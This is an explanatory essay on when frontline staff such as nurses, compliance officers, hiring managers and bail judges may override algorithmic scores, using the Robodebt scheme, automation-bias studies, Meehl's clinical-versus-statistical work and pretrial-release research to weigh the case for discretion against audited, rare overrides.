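# Organizational authority to override AI outputs in frontline work

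## What it means to override an algorithm at work

Hospitals, welfare offices, courts, police forces and online platforms use software that scores, flags or ranks the people and cases their staff deal with. In many of these workplaces, a person still makes the final decision, and official policy lets that person disagree with the software. Overriding an algorithm means using that permission to decide a case differently from what the software's output suggests. Governments often rely on this permission, under legal duties that vary from place to place. Green (2022) collected 41 laws, guidance papers and manuals that prescribe a role for human judgment alongside a public-sector algorithm in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*.

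Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, had to decide whether to follow an alert that marked one of her patients as having sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong and thought the algorithm didn't account for his leukemia. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, relays her account that hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved departing from it, and that she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. "I can't know why," she said of such alerts. "I just have to do it." She drew the patient's blood, though the draw could expose him to infection and add to his costs, and the test came back negative.

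The hospital describes the same rules differently. It told the Journal that it recommends the protocol but does not require it, that nurses should use their judgment and contact the physician, and that it disciplines nobody for overriding an algorithm unless doing so is blatantly against standards of care. Both accounts may be honest, but permission to override will not change what a nurse does if she does not believe she has it.

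### The terms

A *frontline worker*, such as Beebe, a caseworker, a police officer or a content moderator, applies an organization's rules to individual people or cases. The *output* is the score, flag, alert, match, recommendation or draft decision that the system gives that worker. An *override* is a decision by an authorized person that departs from the output. A nurse who dismisses an alert unread may leave the same record in the log, but often because of *alert fatigue*, the loss of attention that comes from receiving too many warnings, most of them unhelpful. *Discretion* is a worker's freedom to decide a case on its own facts. *Formal authority* is a narrower, written power to decide against the output, which others in the organization must respect. These definitions assume software that advises a person, whereas an *AI agent*, a system that carries out a series of actions toward a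 goal, may already have acted by the time anyone objects.

### Five arrangements

In the loosest arrangement, the worker may ignore the algorithm's advice. American judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial often see a score from the Public Safety Assessment, and its developer, Arnold Ventures, stresses that they need not follow it. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, a tool that predicts re-arrest, wants agencies to encourage staff to override the computed risk when their professional judgment differs. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare supervisors have full discretion over which calls to investigate, whatever the county's screening score. Green quotes all three organizations and notes that they gave these assurances under heavy public scrutiny, presenting discretion as a safeguard against mistaken predictions.

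A second option is to allow the override but require a written reason. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Officials must explain themselves if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom-of-information requests. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The Home Office, quoted by the ICO, Britain's information regulator, says staff may accept or reject recommendations and have no targets for either. Both accounts can be true, because officials may be free to reject a recommendation even though accepting it is less work. A written reason gives a reviewer something to check. Requiring one for acceptances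 too would keep that benefit and remove this incentive to accept, but officials would have to write much more.

Some workers can override with a supervisor's approval, which is how Beebe understood her own position. Software can enforce this with a *hard stop*, an alert that blocks the worker from going on until she meets a condition or someone else approves. More often, a person enforces it. Adam Hart, an emergency-room nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was treating a newly arrived patient with dangerously low blood pressure when a sepsis flag came up, and the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not cope with the volume, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction, and Hart refused. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that a physician who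 overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. (IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports that the physician's intervention led to a slow infusion of fluids.) Hart had enough discretion to notice the catheter but no formal authority, and the patient's treatment changed because a doctor happened to be in earshot.

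An organization can also permit overrides in one direction only. A child-protection office might let a screener investigate a family with a low score but forbid her to close the file on a family with a high one. A similar rule exists at the Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, where, according to the intensive-care nurse Elven Mitchell, policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. He told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts are false. A nurse who is worried about a patient can presumably make an extra check, but she cannot skip one that an alert requires. Kaiser replied that decisions remain with its care teams.

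In the last arrangement, workers cannot override the output at all. National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, surveyed more than 2,300 of its members in early 2024. In facilities that score patients' risks or likely outcomes, 40% said they could not modify the score to reflect their own judgment. Where devices generate assessments of pain or wounds from images and sound, 29% said they could not change the result. A nurse who cannot change a score may still act against it by treating the patient as she sees fit, unless the score determines something she cannot supply, such as the hours of nursing care allotted to a ward.

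Nobody seems to know precisely how common each arrangement is. In another survey, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, the same union put the question only to nurses who said AI had prompted them to make choices against their patients' interests. Of these nurses, 17% could override the algorithm, 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31% could not override it at all. They made up 24% of the 1,042 respondents, or about 250 people, and all of them had a grievance and were answering a union that campaigns on the issue. The figures therefore show that these arrangements coexist in American hospitals, but they are a poor guide to the proportions.

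### What a worker needs in order to disagree

To use any of these permissions, a worker needs time, formal authority, safety from punishment, and information about the case and the output.

Workers often know the situation in front of them but usually don't know why the algorithm produced its output. Bedside staff see things that never enter the medical record; Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy professor at Berkeley, gave Scientific American the examples of how patients answer questions and how they walk. Beebe knew about the patient's leukemia but did not know which readings had triggered the alert, so she could not tell whether the leukemia explained it.

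Time matters because checking an output takes longer than accepting it. Reviewers also need authority in practice as well as on paper. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where the reviewer's actions have no effect. Workers must also be safe from punishment, and American nurses' unions have been demonstrating for protection from discipline when a nurse disregards automated advice. Milder consequences can also deter overrides. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who expect to file a report after each override, and doubt that they could explain themselves well in it, may accept an output they believe is wrong.

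Their own list of conditions comes from moral philosophy and overlaps with these four. An effective overseer has causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive through a dull shift, has no counterpart among the four needs, and an employer can secure it only indirectly, through job design. On their account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so a worker who lacks power or knowledge is not responsible for an error she lets through. Organizations tend to hold her responsible anyway. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) observes that staff who work with decision software mostly keep final responsibility for the decision but have no say in whether their employer adopts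 the software.

Frontline workers were short of these things long before employers introduced risk scores. In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1969) used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal constantly with citizens, have considerable independence on the job, and can greatly affect those citizens' lives. His cases were police officers, teachers and lower-court judges. They work toward conflicting goals, under threat or challenge to their authority, and with too few resources. Lipsky listed time, information and access to information among the resources they lack. A police officer breaking up a bar fight, for example, may have no time to find out who started it and so arrest both men. Workers cope by developing routines and simplifications, and in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) Lipsky argued that these habits,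 repeated over thousands of cases, in effect become the policy the public receives. A risk score is another simplification, and it is convenient because it comes ready-made and with the employer's approval. Lipsky's definition covers only public employees, but much of his description also fits nurses in private hospitals and moderators at technology companies.

Work pressure only partly explains why people go along with wrong outputs. *Automation bias*, first described in aviation, is the tendency to follow a system's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Mosier and colleagues' classic definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, is slightly wider and describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This produces commission errors, where someone acts on a wrong output, and omission errors, where someone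 misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment with software that warns of unsafe prescriptions, found both. The software reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% when its support was correct and increased them by 86.6% when it was incorrect.

Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The researchers had made up the 40 suggestions and made 12 wrong on purpose, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a real product. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues,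 2026) found a much milder effect with an actual AI model. In that study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the model's estimate in view. Seeing the model's estimates improved their accuracy overall, but they abandoned a correct first estimate for wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Time limits did not make these reversals more frequent but did make the resulting errors larger.

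More accurate software does not eliminate automation bias and may increase it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of US military cadets with the general public, cites an earlier review in which people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. People have some reason to check less when a system is nearly always right, because checking takes attention away from other things.

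### When overriding helps

Suppose a system issues 1,000 flags, 200 of them wrong, and each flag calls for a yes-or-no decision. If staff follow every flag, the office makes 200 errors. Now suppose two workers each handle the same 1,000 flags.

| | First worker | Second worker |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 150 | 300 |
| Worker right, flag wrong | 90 | 110 |
| Worker wrong, flag right | 60 | 190 |
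| Wrong flags left standing | 110 | 90 |
| Errors in the end | 170 | 280 |
| Override rate (share of all outputs overridden) | 15% | 30% |
| Catch rate (share of wrong outputs overridden) | 45% | 55% |
| Override precision (share of overrides that were right) | 60% | 37% |

The first worker reduces the errors from 200 to 170. The second catches more of the wrong flags but also spoils 190 good decisions, which leaves the office worse off than if she had followed every flag. Her overrides are right 37% of the time, while random overrides would be right 20% of the time, so she has real skill but not enough of it. A manager could not tell which of these two people to worry about from the override rate alone, although it is the number an organization can most easily pull from its logs.

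Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, and they seldom are. Let a right override gain G and a wrong one lose L. If a worker's precision is p, each override is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, and that is positive only when

p > L / (G + L).

If the gain from a right override (G) equals the loss from a wrong one (L), precision must exceed 50% for overriding to help, so the first worker passes and the second fails. If G is three times L, the threshold falls to 25% and both workers' overrides help. Judging the second worker's extra overrides on their own is a stricter test. Suppose she overrides everything the first worker does plus another 150 flags. Only 20 of those 150 overrides are right, about 13%, so they help only if G is more than six and a half times L.

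A worker whose overrides are useful with one system can also do harm with a more accurate one, even if she overrides at the same rates. The first worker overrides 45% of wrong flags and 7.5% of right ones. If a better system produced only 20 wrong flags in 1,000, she would correct 9 errors and introduce about 74. Her precision would drop to 11%, and the office would have roughly 85 errors instead of 20.

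In practice G, L and p are all hard to know. Measuring precision and catch rate requires someone to find out which flags were wrong, and an override can make that impossible. If Beebe had skipped the blood test, she would have had no result to prove her right. The sum also leaves out cases the system never flagged, which is where omission errors occur. Even rough values help. For Beebe, a right override would have spared the patient a needle and some expense, while a wrong one could have delayed treatment for a potentially fatal condition. If that harm is fifty times as large as the benefit, a nurse in her position should override only when she is more than 98% sure. Hart's threshold was far lower, because the treatment he refused to give could have done grave harm.

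## The case for letting frontline staff overrule the output

Supporters of frontline discretion want workers like Hart, the nurse who refused to start the fluids, to have formal authority to act on what they see. Lipsky made the classic case for this view in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, arguing that much of frontline work is too complicated to reduce to a program and that the public wants compassion and flexibility from officials as well as impartiality. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka added in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017) that the rules officials apply are often vague and conflicting, so officials cannot avoid making moral judgments. Unions of nurses and public servants press for similar authority.

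Supporters argue that frontline workers know things the software may never receive, such as the explanation a client gives a caseworker at the desk. This argument is strongest for what workers learn face to face, because software is able to read more of what an office keeps on file. Even with complete data, whoever writes the rules must guess in advance which circumstances will matter. For example, a rule that asks people for old payslips fails when someone can't get them because their employer has gone out of business.

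Supporters also argue that the state owes each person a decision based on her own circumstances. If an office cuts a woman's benefit because people with similar records usually under-report their earnings, she can reasonably ask it to look at her own earnings. Many supporters would say she has this claim even if the statistical rule makes fewer mistakes than a caseworker would. A critic can answer that the state owes her the correct amount of money, set by whichever method is most often accurate. The two sides disagree only when individual judgment is less accurate than the rule, and even then an appeal tribunal might satisfy her claim without giving frontline staff any new power.

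Supporters also argue that frontline staff, who handle outputs every day, may be the first to notice that a tool is failing everywhere. The standard example is Robodebt, an Australian program that recovered supposed welfare overpayments from July 2015 to November 2019. Its software divided one number and compared the result with another, so it was not AI in any modern sense. Staff could see that particular debts were false and told their managers, but could not stop those debts.

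### How averaging created false debts

Australia's Centrelink pays benefits by the fortnight and reduces them when a recipient earns more than a set amount in that fortnight. The tax office's figure from each employer can cover the whole year. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which then included Centrelink, compared the two sets of records and asked recipients to explain any discrepancy online. If a recipient did not respond, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given and treated the result as the recipient's actual income in each fortnight. This account comes from the overview by the royal commission, a public inquiry that examined the scheme in 2022 and 2023, as reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

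Suppose, with simplified rates, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman works for the first 13 fortnights of the year at $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights, and receives $500 in each, or $6,500 in all. She has declared everything correctly and owes nothing. Her employer, however, has reported $26,000 for the full year, and the software does this:

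- Averaged income: $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight
- Apparent overpayment: ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450 a fortnight
- Debt: $450 × 13 = $5,850

With the 10% penalty the department could add, the demand comes to $6,435, almost everything she received. The sums are correct, but they are based on the assumption that she earned half of her wages in months when she was not working. The result would have been right if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight and hidden it. Australian law required the department to use a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that support would reach people when they needed it.

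### What compliance officers lost

Before Robodebt, a discrepancy only started an investigation. Each year the department chose about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, used legal powers to make the employer supply exact pay details. Officers used income averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the result matched their actual earnings.

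Robodebt put the burden of proof on recipients. The department planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, and its projected savings depended on keeping staff out of most of them. The department left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters and told officers to send people online. Recipients had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Tenille Collins, an official who had expressed reservations about the proposal in 2014, told the royal commission that "we weren't even going to attempt to go to employers", according to The New Daily's *Robodebt rushed royal commission hears* (2023).

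Officers could also no longer use evidence they already had. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, selected from the final report by the lobby group Self Employed Australia, includes a whistleblower's complaint that officers were "not allowed to check the results" against documents a person had supplied earlier. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, describes the same restriction in 7am's *The woman who exposed Robodebt* (2025), a podcast interview first published in 2023. She says that checking the record for thirty seconds was sometimes enough to stop a false debt.

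Spending thirty seconds on each of the 866,857 planned reviews would take about 7,200 hours, or roughly a year's work for four officers. Contacting every employer would have cost far more, and the department had reason to want a cheaper process than its old one. But stopping officers from using the file can't have saved much, and each false debt could create more work when the recipient called or asked for a review.

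### Colleen Taylor's warnings

Taylor joined the public service in 1984 and spent much of her career checking whether Centrelink's decisions were correct. She recalls a senior manager visiting her office in 2015 to explain that the department would now routinely average income. This baffled her colleagues, who had always tried to avoid averaging. She says it did not occur to them that the method might be illegal, so they tried to apply it as fairly as they could.

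By early 2016 Taylor was writing to her supervisor and an internal help desk about cases in which the file disproved the debt. In *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, Macdonald (2023) quotes her complaint that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". Taylor described this as taking part in a fraudulent act. According to the podcast, her manager did nothing and an assistant director rebuked her.

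In September 2016 the department expanded the online system from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process, and the press was running many stories about people who owed nothing. Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary (its most senior official), wrote to staff that there had been "no changes to how we assess income". The Canberra Times reports that Taylor replied in February that Campbell was being misled, and set out what had changed.

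Campbell telephoned Taylor and arranged for her to speak with two of Campbell's staff the next day. Taylor still believed that averaging was lawful, so she concentrated on the harm it was doing and the failures in the process. After what she remembers as several hours, she heard her evidence summed up as a point about speed, that the old process was laborious and the new one would be quicker. Officials assured her they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change, and then received a letter reminding her that she could face two years in prison for disclosing what she had learned at work.

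Other employees told the commission that they had been threatened. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) quotes anonymous submissions from several of them. One said that managers told staff to "shut up and just do our job". Another reported losing their job after raising calculation errors with the secretary, and a third, worn down by distressed callers, had stopped questioning decisions they knew were wrong. These accounts are hard to check, and the employees wrote them after the government had conceded that averaging alone could not prove a debt. That may be why some remember recognizing the scheme as illegal from the first day, while Taylor does not. Her emails are better evidence because she wrote them at the time.

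Unlike Taylor, who could often tell that a debt was false but had no authority to stop it, Luke Baker had a formal role in correcting debts. As an authorised review officer from 2014 to 2017, he re-examined decisions that recipients disputed, but he could not see where the debts came from. InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023) reports his testimony that the debt team no longer explained how it had arrived at each debt and that the department gave staff no training in reviewing averaged debts.

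In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off debts totaling A$1.751 billion. These figures cover every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and some of those people had been overpaid. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her report of July 2023. She also wrote of Taylor that "the shame is that people of her calibre were not listened to," as quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt hero awarded King’s Birthday honour*.

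### How far the example reaches

Robodebt is good evidence that staff can know an output is wrong and lack the authority to act on it, but weaker evidence that frontline staff are the first to spot a failing system. In November 2014, before Taylor had heard of the plan, David Mason, a policy official at the Department of Social Services, refused to support it because averaging was inconsistent with the law. The department's lawyers had raised the same concern. Frontline staff added knowledge the lawyers lacked about how the method went wrong in particular files, such as those where the system had counted one employer twice.

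The scheme is also weak evidence on whether overrides are right on average, because its error rate was so high. The commission concluded from the 2015 pilot that about 60% of the planned reviews could be expected to end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Even an officer who rejected results at random would be right about 60% of the time, so a high success rate there would be little evidence of how staff would do with a more accurate tool.

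Taylor could point to documents. A payslip in the file that contradicts a debt is strong evidence that any other officer could check. A caseworker's feeling that a family is safe, or a police officer's feeling that a suspect is lying, is harder to verify and may be wrong much more often. Robodebt therefore makes a good case for letting staff overrule the output when they have documentary evidence, but gives much less support to a general right to act on instinct.

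Selection bias is also a problem. Governments do not hold royal commissions into mistaken warnings, so the public hears about Taylor but not about employees who objected to a sound system. Supporters of discretion know that workers can misuse it. Zacka describes officials who become indifferent to their clients, or who see themselves mainly as enforcers against cheating, and an official of the second kind might use an override power to raise more debts. To find out how often workers are right, researchers need to follow many decisions, including those where the system was correct, as some child-protection studies have tried to do.

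### Correcting a case and stopping a system

If the department had let Taylor cancel any debt that the file disproved, the people whose files reached her would have been much better off. But the department had designed the online process so that most files would never reach an officer, and it was sending 20,000 letters a week. An override helps only in cases that a worker sees, so the averaging would have continued in the others.

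The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set aside Centrelink's decisions, had more power over individual debts than any compliance officer. Its members cancelled a number of debts because income averaging alone could not prove them. The department carried out the tribunal's directions in those cases but ignored the reasoning and kept averaging other people's income. It should have referred the decisions to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, to consider an appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore.

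Correcting a single case can help keep a faulty system running. When a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it from other evidence and reduced it to nil, hoping to end the case, rather than defend averaging and obtain a ruling on whether it was lawful. The commission also found that when people pursued for alleged debts died by suicide, the department may have reviewed the individual case, but neither department substantively reviewed the system.

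Even a senior official, former Department of Social Services group manager Paul McBride, told the commission that he had no authority to intervene in the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Senior official claims department was ‘double-crossed’ on legality of robodebt* (2023). He and his colleagues had advised Human Services that averaging could not go ahead. Human Services itself paused the online system in January 2017, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records, but it used the pause to improve recipients' experience of the process. The system resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, concluded in April that it complied with the law.

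The Ombudsman reached that conclusion without a full and honest account from officials. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. It also found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 as they prepared the proposal for a Cabinet committee. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct but referred neither to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence. It concluded that the other four people it investigated, including Campbell and the former minister Scott Morrison, had not acted corruptly under the law. The scheme ended only in November 2019, after the government's Solicitor-General had advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and as a second Federal Court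 challenge, *Amato*, was about to settle on the same basis.

Halting a system requires different evidence from correcting a case. One officer with one payslip can establish that a debt is false, but she cannot tell from the files on her own desk how often the method fails. By investigating a random sample of 400 files, an organization could estimate an error rate near 60% to within about five percentage points. Wrongly halting a system can also do more harm than wrongly canceling a debt, because it delays every correct decision along with the false ones, while the canceled debt loses the government only that debt. This is a good reason to let frontline staff correct individual cases themselves but give them only the right to trigger an independent check of the system, with a pause if the check confirms the problem. If officers recorded why they overrode each output, a run of overrides for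 the same reason could trigger that check automatically.

In the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), Holmes recommends that Services Australia, the department's successor, consult frontline staff about new programs and respond to their feedback. She also recommends a clear route for people to seek review of automated decisions, and asks the government to consider a body to audit such systems. None of her recommendations would give a compliance officer authority to cancel an automated debt or force a review of the software. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle, but in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions.

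The main public-sector union has also asked mostly for staff to be heard. Its national secretary, Melissa Donnelly, told The Canberra Times that frontline employees should have input into policies and programs. Russell Ayres, an academic who once worked at Social Services, suggested bringing junior staff into senior leadership meetings. Either change might have exposed the problem with averaging earlier. But Taylor was heard, at the request of the head of her department, and the averaging still continued for more than two years.

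## The case for keeping overrides rare and audited

Frontline workers who consider an override usually have weaker evidence than Colleen Taylor's payslips, and most use a system more accurate than Robodebt. Many psychologists and economists think these workers should nearly always follow the system's output, and that organizations should allow overrides, expect few, and check how they turn out.

### Meehl's broken leg

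The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic argument in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared two ways of predicting behavior, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. An expert can weigh the facts in his head (clinical prediction), or a formula can combine them according to how often each outcome followed in past cases (statistical prediction). Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a few possible answers and assumed that both methods used the same information. The formulas seldom did worse than the experts and often did much better.

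Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, retells Meehl's earliest example. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point for each of 21 favorable factors, such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, as did 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his method with two prison psychiatrists, who could answer "uncertain". The first psychiatrist was correct for 85% of the men he expected to succeed on parole and 30% of those he expected to fail. Burgess's method, which made a prediction for every man, was correct for 86% and 51%. Later reviews reached similar conclusions. Recht summarizes a 2000 analysis by Grove and colleagues that covered 136 predictions. The formula was clearly better in 46% of them, the expert was clearly better in fewer than 6%, and there was little difference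 in the rest.

Recht thinks the formulas win almost by definition, because Meehl scored both formulas and experts on their average performance. If 70% of a group of prisoners with identical records will complete parole, a formula that predicts success for all of them is right 70% of the time. An expert who predicts success for 70% and failure for 30%, without knowing which are which, is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). She can beat the formula only if she knows something that isn't in the record.

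Meehl gave the example of a professor who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict that he'll stay home this week. Meehl accepted that a clinician sometimes notices facts like this, but he insisted that somebody count how often the clinician's special predictions come true, or, in his words, "check up on him actuarially."

### Why people find too many broken legs

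A broken leg almost rules out a trip to the movies. Most facts that workers notice are much weaker evidence, and a relevant fact may still be too weak to reverse a prediction. Suppose the professor goes to the movies on 90 of 100 Fridays, and has a cold on 9 of those 90 and on 3 of the 10 when he stays home. Colds are three times as common on the Fridays he stays home, so a cold is evidence that he will stay home. But he still goes to the movies on 9 of the 12 Fridays when he has a cold, so a colleague who hears him coughing and predicts a night at home will be wrong three times out of four. To reverse a prediction that is right 90% of the time, a fact has to be more than nine times as common when the prediction is wrong as when it is right.

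Hardly anyone does this calculation at work. The colleague hears the cough herself but sees the other Fridays only as a number in a table. She may also count the same fact twice. For example, a judge may see a long arrest record and decide that a defendant is more dangerous than his score suggests, forgetting that the score already includes his arrests.

Experience does not reliably correct these mistakes, because workers often never learn that an override was wrong. If a judge jails a defendant despite the software's recommendation to release him, she cannot find out whether he would have appeared for his court date.

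### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms hiring for similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-center work. Applicants completed an online questionnaire, and software rated them green, yellow or red based on which answers had predicted success among earlier workers. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they preferred. The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, which let the researchers estimate its effect. Workers hired using the test stayed about 25% longer, a useful gain in a job where the median hire lasted 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training.

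The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over an unhired green one, or a red applicant over an unhired yellow or green one. They divided this count by the largest number of exceptions possible with the manager's applicants and vacancies, so that having few green applicants would not make a manager seem more prone to exceptions. On average, the 445 managers made about 22% of their possible exceptions.

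Managers who made more exceptions ended up with worse workers, although they should have ended up with better ones if they made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed. Among managers at the same site with similar applicants, those who made exceptions at a rate one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time. A more direct comparison uses applicants whom a manager passed over but who got a job there in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer than those reds. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance.

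Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers were giving up some tenure to get faster workers. They had hourly output for about a quarter of the hires, and in that group, managers who made more exceptions did not appear to hire more productive people.

A bigger weakness is that the data do not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down appears to have overruled the test. The result still held when the researchers kept only cases with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where that error is less likely. It may not hold for more skilled jobs, where an interview could reveal more. These managers also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

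### Bail judges, and the few who beat the algorithm

The hiring study shows that frequent overriding went with worse results, but it doesn't show how many managers overrode well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates the share of judges who override well when making pretrial release decisions. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A simple points system scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

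A judge may agree with the tool about who is riskiest but override it because she wants to release more people than its designers did. To control for that preference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they estimated the misconduct rate if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The judges' own choices produced a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher on average, an increase of roughly 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 reported the same pattern.

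The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used. They had similar politics and years of experience, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm included. The less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that they also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which somebody else had committed a serious violent offense while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, without any detectable improvement in their results. They were treating an unrelated case as a reason to override the algorithm, although the researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive.

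The study provides little evidence about what judges learn face to face. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything during it. The best judges therefore got much of their advantage from written reports, and software has become much better at reading those since 2020. Recht notes that large language models can now process detailed health records, which no formula in Meehl's day could use. Even fewer judges might beat a newer bail tool that took account of a defendant's mental illness or finances, but these data can't show whether that is true.

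### The outcomes nobody sees

Comparing judges with the algorithm requires knowing how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody can observe. This is an example of the *selective labels problem*, in which the data contain outcomes only for people whom an earlier decision let through. Hiring data have the same gap, because a rejected applicant has no tenure to measure.

Good overrides can look pointless when an analysis covers only the defendants who were released. If a judge detains exactly those low-scoring defendants who would have fled, the low-scoring defendants she releases will all behave well. An analyst who looks only at them will conclude that releasing everyone with a low score would have been safe, even though the judge had detained the defendants the algorithm got wrong.

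The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so different judges saw comparable defendants. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate how often defendants would miss court or be arrested if all of them were released. Suppose one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants, and 10% of those she releases miss court or are arrested. Another releases 90%, and the figure is 11%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 12% for the whole group, including the people whom real judges detained. The researchers did this with all the judges and at many score cutoffs. Without using the random assignment, they could have said only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

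The 90% figure thus depends on an extrapolation, though a fairly safe one, because many judges released nearly everybody in most of the score groups and other methods of extrapolating gave similar answers. Few welfare offices or hospitals could repeat the exercise, since they seldom assign cases at random. Even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to show reliably which judges were in the successful 10%, so a court that wanted to let only its best judges override would have trouble picking them out.

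### Reasons, audits and caps

An organization that cannot identify which workers override best needs rules that work for everyone. One such rule is to require workers to justify each override in writing with a fact the system lacks, such as "she has a dialysis catheter" rather than "something feels wrong." If the same fact keeps coming up, the designers can add it to the system. The drawback is that a worker whose unease is justified may be unable to put it into words.

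Somebody has to check whether overrides were right, and checking a random sample takes less work than checking them all. The sample should include outputs that workers accepted, because an audit of overrides alone can show how often overrides are right but not what share of the AI's errors workers catch. It also subjects only workers who disagree with the AI to scrutiny. Small samples are of little use for judging individuals. If 60% of a worker's overrides are right, an audit of 100 will estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points, and an audit of 30 to within about 18. An office may need to pool a whole team's results to get a useful estimate.

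The results should then go back to the staff. Hoffman and colleagues suggest telling managers more about how their hires turned out, or tying pay more closely to performance. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider a defendant's finances when they set bail, but neither team tested its suggestions.

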